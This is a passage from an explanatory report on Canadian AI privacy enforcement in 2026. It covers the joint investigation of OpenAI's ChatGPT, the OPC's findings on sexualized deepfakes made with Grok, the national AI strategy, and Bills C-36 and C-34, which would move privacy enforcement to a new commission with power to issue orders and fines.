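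Alberta and British Columbia could not follow the OPC because their statutes define implied consent more precisely. One form requires people to voluntarily provide their information to the organization for the purpose in question, and another requires notice and a reasonable chance to decline. OpenAI had met neither requirement, and neither law accepts changing public expectations as a substitute. The two regulators declined to rule on later models, but the OPC's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) states that under these laws OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for scraped data, which makes a different conclusion about those models unlikely.

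In Quebec, OpenAI also argued that its training data fell under an exemption for journalistic, historical or genealogical material. The Quebec regulator accepted that some news datasets might qualify but rejected the claim for the web as a whole and for ChatGPT's answers. The test it applied requires journalism to inform a community about issues the community values, involve original production and follow a discipline aimed at accuracy. A model that predicts likely words for one user at a time does not meet this test. The regulator also found that OpenAI had not documented how it informed people or, where necessary, obtained their consent.

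The three offices other than Quebec's found that OpenAI should also have obtained express consent to train on users' own conversations, even though the practice had passed the appropriate-purposes test. Quebec's regulator accepted the notice given to account holders and users of the mobile app, but not the notice on the free web version. It also found that Quebec law required OpenAI to leave training on users' chats off by default.

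### The remaining issues and OpenAI's commitments

The offices also found fault with OpenAI on the other five issues, although Quebec's regulator made no finding on openness or accuracy because its law differs.

| Issue | Legal test | Finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | What OpenAI changed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Clear information about data practices | Unclear that training data could include blogs, forums and social media | Canadian blog post; fuller account of sources and a notice to signed-out users within three months |
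| Accuracy | Information accurate enough for its intended use | No general assessment of accuracy about individuals; weak warnings | Web search with cited sources; published accuracy assessments |
| Access, correction and deletion | A workable way to see and correct one's information | Exports hard to read; little help if OpenAI could not verify whom the data concerned | More readable exports within six months; a way to block specific details about public figures |
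| Retention | Limits on how long a company keeps data | No final deletion policy at launch; no schedule for scraped data | Formal retention schedules; a report on controls over retired datasets within six months |
| Accountability | Responsibility for information under a company's control | Launch without established accuracy levels or retention rules | Quarterly reports to the offices until it meets its commitments |

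Some privacy rights, such as deletion, fit generative AI poorly. OpenAI said it cannot remove a person's information from a trained model, because training adjusts billions of numerical weights and stores no separate record to erase. It can block the person's details from ChatGPT's answers and filter them from future training, but only after verifying that the details belong to the requester. If someone with a common name asks for access to the training data, OpenAI may say only whether the name appears there.

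The OPC classed the complaint as "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but had made or promised adequate changes. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne (2026) said these changes would address his concerns under PIPEDA. Alberta and British Columbia called the complaint unresolved because of consent. According to the overview, Quebec left both consent and retention unresolved, but the OPC's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists only consent. The three-month and six-month deadlines passed in August and November 2026. OpenAI's progress reports go to the regulators, and it has not committed to publishing them.

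### Grok and responsibility for deepfakes

The OPC spent three years investigating ChatGPT and five months investigating Grok. xAI develops the Grok chatbot, and its sister company X Corp. offers it on the social media platform X. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image model that was better at preserving a real person's face. In late December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Users soon got around the safeguards and produced sexualized images of real people, including children.

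The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images worldwide in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. The OPC took no position on this estimate. X Corp. said it removed 126 posts after users in Canada reported them, and xAI had no reliable way to count the images made on its separate app and website.

The Commissioner opened the case on 15 January 2026 and published his findings on 11 June. He first had to decide whether a fabricated picture is personal information. PIPEDA defines the term as information about an identifiable individual and does not require it to be true. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) concluded that because a deepfake appears to be about a specific person, it is that person's information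 even if everything except the face is invented. This reading is sensible because PIPEDA's accuracy rules would have nothing to correct if false information fell outside the law.

The OPC required express consent from the person depicted because sexualized images are sensitive, people who post holiday photos do not expect them to be used this way, and the potential harm is severe. The companies had no process for obtaining consent and said they did not need one because users wrote the prompts and bore primary responsibility for the results. They also said that users made the images for personal or artistic purposes, which PIPEDA exempts.

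The OPC disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. They also collected users' prompts, images and posts, according to their own privacy policies. A user may well be responsible too, but that does not make the company's commercial activity personal. A month earlier, the four offices had rejected a similar argument from OpenAI because the personal-use exemption protects individuals, not organizations.

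The OPC also found the practice inappropriate under the reasonable-person test. An image editor was a legitimate product, but the companies could have offered one with stronger safeguards from the start. The OPC accepted that checking the consent of everyone depicted might be impractical on a platform like X, but held that this did not excuse the companies, since they had created the difficulty by designing and releasing the tool as they did.

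The companies' privacy impact assessments show how they missed the danger. X Corp. had assessed Aurora, the previous image model, but did not update the document to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the launch and more than two months after the scandal began. The update cited the December incident as evidence that the company's response protocol was effective. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which answers users in public threads, because it saw the account as another way to reach existing features. But the account's replies were public by default, so an abusive image could reach everyone in the thread. xAI had considered the risk that people would use Grok for sexual exploitation, and rated the periodic generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk.

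### The recommendations on Grok

The Commissioner recommended that the companies:

- suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards prevented sexualized deepfakes;
- set up a formal process within six months for anticipating privacy problems in new products;
- provide an annual independent audit of Grok's safeguards until the problem was fully resolved;
- show within six months that they regularly looked for deepfakes that got past the safeguards;
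- report within three months on planned improvements to user warnings and risk assessments.

They refused the first, arguing that a suspension was unwarranted because they were taking all reasonable steps. They agreed to the others but disputed the findings. They had blocked the @Grok account from making such images on 8 January, extended the block to their other services on 14 January and later improved the detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing. X Corp. said that its early measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations" by about half, but it did not give the baseline figure, and xAI gave no comparable figures for its own app. The OPC found that neither company had shown that the newer safeguards worked, and it left the matter unresolved. The companies promised quarterly reports with statistics.

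### What the Commissioner could not do

The Commissioner could not order a suspension or fine the companies, so he could only apply to the Federal Court. He normally had a year from his report to do so, and he did not need another complainant's consent because he had initiated both the Grok and ChatGPT complaints himself. He does not appear to have applied over Grok by early December 2026.

The court route is slow, and the judge hears the case afresh instead of simply enforcing the Commissioner's findings. In 2019 the OPC found that Facebook had not obtained valid consent for sharing users' data with outside apps. The Federal Court dismissed the Commissioner's case in 2023, the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2024, and the Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal on 19 March 2026. The Supreme Court had not ruled when the ChatGPT report came out in May. Its decision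 could affect both AI cases, because the appeal court had held that a company cannot escape its duties by saying its business model makes compliance impossible. The four offices cited that ruling against OpenAI, and the OPC used similar reasoning about Grok.

Negotiation is quicker, but the Commissioner has little to threaten a company with. Meta's *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), published on 3 December, promised "reasonable efforts" to improve how people recover hacked or disabled accounts, and the OPC paused its investigation. If Meta falls short, the Commissioner can give it 30 days to respond and then resume the investigation, which would end in recommendations.

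*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) set out the changes Dufresne wanted from Parliament. He asked for the power to issue binding orders and impose monetary penalties, and for a legal duty on organizations to build privacy into their products and conduct privacy impact assessments for high-risk activities.

Grok is a stronger case for orders than ChatGPT, because the Commissioner had identified a specific step and the companies had refused to take it. In the ChatGPT case, the three provincial regulators responded to OpenAI with recommendations and monitoring, even though they can issue binding orders and all of them left consent unresolved. An order about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would also have come too late, because OpenAI had retired the models in July 2024 and April 2025. A fine could still have penalized the company for how it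 trained them.

A duty to conduct privacy impact assessments would have forced X Corp. to assess Grok Imagine earlier, but xAI's experience suggests that the duty would achieve little unless a regulator could challenge a poor assessment. On 15 June 2026, four days after the Grok findings, the government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new statute (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, 2026).

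## The 2026 strategy and the plan to move privacy enforcement

ISED did not try again to pass a general AI law after AIDA lapsed. On 4 June 2026 it published a national strategy, "AI for All", which relies mainly on spending and leaves most legal protection to separate bills. Bill C-36 followed on 15 June. It would give people new rights when businesses automate decisions about them, and transfer private-sector privacy enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner to a new commission. Bill C-34, an online safety bill led by Canadian Heritage, the federal culture department, would create that commission.

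### What "AI for All" commits to

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) starts from the premise that AI use and trust in AI are low in Canada. Only 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and one international study ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. The federal government wants 60 percent of businesses to adopt AI by 2034. It plans to spend $500 million on regional adoption programs and $700 million on affordable computing for smaller firms.

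The strategy treats trust as the condition for adoption, but its figures only partly support this. Among firms that do not use AI, 78 percent told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit their goods or services. Better legal protection would not change their minds. Protecting people from bad automated decisions is justified whether or not it helps the government meet its target.

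Most of the trust measures impose no duties on companies. The government will spend $50 million to expand the AI safety institute, which will track new risks and evaluate models. It will also create a certification program for trustworthy AI products and work on watermarks for AI-generated content. It promises to "proactively work with" developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models, to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats. Neither the strategy nor Bill C-36 revives the duties that ISED proposed in 2023 for developers of general-purpose systems. The bill has no AI-specific part like AIDA, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

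The government also plans to buy more AI and speed up federal procurement. It wants to be an "anchor customer" for Canadian firms, a large early buyer whose orders help them win business abroad. A $500 million growth fund would let it take equity stakes in some AI companies. AIDA's critics had already objected to ISED's dual role, and under the strategy the government could also be a customer and part-owner of the firms it regulates.

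The government promises a "human-in-the-loop" approach to "meaningful decisions and tasks" in its own services. The Directive is less strict because it lets Level I and II systems make final decisions alone. The strategy does not mention the Directive, so it is unclear whether the promise would change anything for those systems.

### Bill C-36 and automated decisions

*Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The bill defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". As under the Directive, this includes simple rule-based software and tools that only advise a person.

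The duties apply when a system makes a prediction, recommendation or decision about someone that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on them. Bill C-27 had used the broader phrase "significant impact", and Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* discusses the change. A refused mortgage would almost certainly meet the new test, but it might be harder to show that a personalized price does.

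Suppose a bank's model scores a loan application and the bank turns the applicant down. Under the bill, the bank must already have published a general account of how it uses such systems. If the applicant asks in writing, the bank has 30 days to explain the result in plain language, and can extend that by up to 30 more. The explanation must cover the type and source of the personal information the system used, and the reasons or main factors behind the result. The bank must also let the applicant write to an employee who can review the result, but the bill does not expressly require that employee to reconsider it.

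Trade secrets may cause disputes. A company can refuse access to personal information if granting it would reveal confidential commercial information, although it must release whatever it can reasonably separate. As worded, the exception covers access to the information but not the explanation, so a bank could not withhold the explanation simply by citing a secret scoring formula.

The table compares these duties with the Directive's, using the 2023 text of the Directive for the duties that depend on impact level.

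| | Bill C-36 | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organizations engaged in commercial activity | Federal departments |
| What triggers the duties | A possible legal or similarly significant effect | A role in an administrative decision |
| Notice | A general public account | A published AIA; notice to clients from Level II |
| Explanation | Individual, on request | General at Levels I and II; individual with every denial at Levels III and IV |
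| Human review | A chance to write to an employee able to review the result | A human final decision at Levels III and IV; information at every level on how to challenge a decision |
| Enforcement | Orders, and fines for some breaches | Administrative consequences |

The Directive protects people better in the most serious cases, because a human decides and the person affected gets an explanation without asking. The bill would do more in routine cases, since someone refused a credit card could demand the main reasons, while under the Directive someone refused a minor benefit by a Level II system is owed only a general explanation of common results.

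The bill's weakness is that people have to know to ask for an explanation. A rejected borrower knows about the rejection and can look up the bank's public account, but someone whom a company has quietly marked as a fraud risk may not know there is anything to explain. ISED made a similar point in defence of AIDA.

### Orders and fines

The new regulator's powers would go well beyond the Privacy Commissioner's. After investigating a complaint, a commissioner within the new body could serve a company with a notice of contravention that sets out a fine, a proposed order or both. The company and the complainant would then have at least 30 days to seek a review. If neither did, the order would take effect as proposed. X Corp. and xAI, which refused the Privacy Commissioner's recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine, would have had to contest or obey such an order.

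Total fines for the breaches found in one investigation could reach $10 million or 3 percent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. For offences such as obstructing an investigation or knowingly disobeying an order, the maximum would be $25 million or 5 percent. A company could avoid a fine, though not necessarily an order, by showing that it took due care or complied with an approved certification program covering the rule it broke. The bill would also let individuals sue for damages.

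The right to an explanation is the bill's most useful right for individuals but one of its least strongly enforced, because violating it is not among the breaches that can lead to a fine. A bank could be fined for publishing no account of its automated systems, but if it refused to explain a particular decision, the regulator would first have to order it to answer, and only a knowing breach of that order would be an offence.

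The list also omits the duty to keep personal information accurate. Under it, the regulator could have fined OpenAI in the ChatGPT investigation over consent, inappropriate collection, retention and openness, but not over false statements about people.

### The proposed Commission

Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce online safety rules. Bill C-36 would rename the commission the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada and add the privacy mandate, as Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) explains. The commission's other concerns would include deepfakes and children's safety online, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s New Privacy Regulator*.

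Cabinet would designate one of the Commission's members, other than its chair, as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. The commissioner would investigate complaints and serve notices. A Privacy and Consumer Data Division, made up of the commissioner and at least one other member, would mediate complaints and approve certification programs.

Other members of the Commission would hear any review, and a party could then appeal to the Federal Court. The commissioner could not sit on a review, but a colleague from the Division could. Bill C-36 drops the separate tribunal that Bill C-27 would have used. The new design is simpler and probably faster, but it gives companies more reason to doubt that the reviewer is impartial.

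The minister responsible for the Act would also have some influence, because the Commission would have to consult the minister when it wrote guidance on enforcement, including when to start a case and how to set fines. In all its privacy work, the Commission would have to consider economic growth, competition and innovation where relevant, alongside the sensitivity of the information and the best interests of children. The sections on the minister's role do not let the minister direct an investigation or overturn an order. In that respect, the new commissioner would be more independent than the commissioner under AIDA would have been.

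The Privacy Commissioner is more independent than either. Cabinet appoints the Commissioner too, but only after consulting the other parties and winning the approval of both houses of Parliament, and the Commissioner reports directly to Parliament. Bill C-36 does not specify whom the Commission would report to. It would add privacy to an annual report required by the Commission's proposed founding statute in Bill C-34. The digital rights group OpenMedia says in *Fix Bill C-36* that the Commission would report to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, who introduced the bill and whose job includes attracting foreign AI investors.

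### The dispute over the move

The government's main argument is that privacy and online safety overlap. Officials gave the example of children's data, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026). A rule that requires a platform to design its service for a child's age also limits the data the platform collects, so two regulators could give a company different instructions about the same feature.

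Grok is an even better example, because a sexualized deepfake is both a misuse of someone's personal information and an online harm. With separate regulators, the victim might have to complain twice, and the company could face two investigations of the same image tool. A single body could examine the product once and order one set of changes. It would also have the power to impose fines, which the Privacy Commissioner lacks.

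The need for fines is a good argument for changing the law but not the regulator, because Parliament could give the Privacy Commissioner the same powers. Bill C-27 would have let him issue binding orders. The overlap with online safety is a stronger reason to change the regulator, but it applies to only part of the work. A dispute over a bank's credit model, for example, has little to do with online safety. Overlap can also be handled through agreements, which Bill C-36 allows the Commission to make with the competition and broadcasting regulators on joint research, information sharing and complaints. The Privacy Commissioner could make similar agreements with an online safety regulator, though working through them would probably be slower than a single investigation.

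Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, calls the change a "seismic shift" that hands privacy to an overloaded commission in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026). The risk is plausible because online safety cases can involve immediate danger to children, and a new agency would find it hard to put a complaint about credit scoring ahead of them. A designated privacy commissioner would help, but the bill requires only one other member in the Division, and that member could also have duties under other laws.

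According to JURIST's *Canada bill would shift private-sector privacy enforcement to new data regulator* (2026), Geist also objected that the Commission would not have to follow the formal rules of evidence that courts use. It could also hold hearings in private. The objection about evidence is a weaker one, because Canadian tribunals often work without formal rules of evidence and the Commission would still have to act fairly. Private hearings are more worrying, because the public learned most of what it knows about OpenAI's and xAI's practices from the Privacy Commissioner's published findings.

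In Canadian Lawyer's *Bill C-36 mixes the old with the new in Canada's privacy overhaul*, the lawyer Guilmain said that the new regulator would be "much closer to the government" and that he knew of no similar model elsewhere. He added that the Privacy Commissioner's office (OPC) had built its expertise and reputation over 25 years, and that a new commission would need time to do the same. Hiring OPC staff could shorten the delay, but AI companies would face an inexperienced regulator just as it gained serious powers.

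The independence objection is the strongest of these because the problem will not go away with time. OpenMedia wants enforcement to stay with the Privacy Commissioner. Parliament could instead keep the single regulator and require both houses to approve its privacy commissioner, which would address much of the objection while preserving the benefits of combining the two mandates.

In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026), Commissioner Philippe Dufresne called the bill "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada" and was pleased that it reflected many of his recommendations. He welcomed its recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, explicit recognition of children's best interests, mandatory privacy impact assessments (PIAs) and stronger enforcement powers. He noted that the bill would move his private-sector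 responsibilities to the Commission, but in the sources from June he neither supported nor opposed the move publicly. He said his office would analyze the bill and give Parliament its views and recommendations, with the goal of making it "the best possible legislation".

### Who would be responsible for what

The Privacy Commissioner would still oversee federal institutions under the Privacy Act, but the bill would not give him new powers to match the Commission's. Businesses would be legally required to conduct PIAs, while departments would still conduct theirs under Treasury Board policy. On Privacy Act reform, the government promises in the strategy only to continue its review, with attention to transparency, privacy and international standards.

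The table shows the main federal bodies responsible in four cases.

| Case | Now | Under the bills |
|---|---|---|
| A department's system for sorting benefit claims | TBS for the Directive; Privacy Commissioner for personal information | No change |
| A bank's credit model | Privacy Commissioner for personal information; OSFI for the bank's model risk | Proposed Commission for personal information; OSFI for model risk |
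| A consumer chatbot | Privacy Commissioner | Proposed Commission for privacy, and for online safety if Bill C-34 covers the service |
| A department using that chatbot | TBS for the department's use; Privacy Commissioner for both the department and the chatbot company | TBS for the department's use; Privacy Commissioner for the department; proposed Commission for the company |

The bills would change little for the benefits claimant. They would give the bank's customer a regulator that can issue orders instead of one that can only make recommendations. A chatbot user whose complaint involved both privacy and safety would gain the most from having a single regulator. Provincial privacy regulators could still investigate within their own jurisdictions, as three of them did with ChatGPT, and the bill would let the Commission work with them.

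Bill C-36 would split the fourth case between two regulators. Suppose an officer uses the chatbot to summarize applicants' medical records, and the company then keeps the records to train its model. Today the Privacy Commissioner can investigate both the department for sharing the records and the company for keeping them. Under the bill, he could investigate only the department, and the Commission would handle the company. The company could face an order and a fine, while the department would still face only recommendations about sharing the records.

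The two regulators would need to exchange evidence in such a case. The bill's section on cooperation with other federal bodies names the broadcasting regulator and the Commissioner of Competition, but not the Privacy Commissioner. Cabinet could add him by regulation. Parliament could avoid the uncertainty by naming him in the section, which matters more because the government plans to buy much more commercial AI.

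### When the changes could take effect

Bill C-36 had made little progress by the summer. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) listed it at second reading in the House of Commons in July, with no activity at that stage, and in August Parliament's record still showed first reading as the latest stage completed. The Privacy Commissioner was still overseeing companies under PIPEDA in early December, when his office published Meta's compliance letter.

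The new privacy statute has no fixed start date. Cabinet would choose one, and could bring different provisions into force at different times. None could start before the part of Bill C-36 that gives the Commission its privacy mandate. That part amends a law that Bill C-34 would create, so the transfer depends on both bills. The government has now tied privacy reform to online safety. In 2022 it tied privacy reform to AI regulation, and both failed together.

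After both bills passed, cabinet would still have to appoint the Commission's members, and the Commission would have to write its hearing rules and enforcement guidance. The Commission might also inherit unfinished cases, including the Grok case and the follow-up on OpenAI's commitments. The bill's table of contents lists only one transitional provision, on regulations, so cabinet may decide what happens to these cases.
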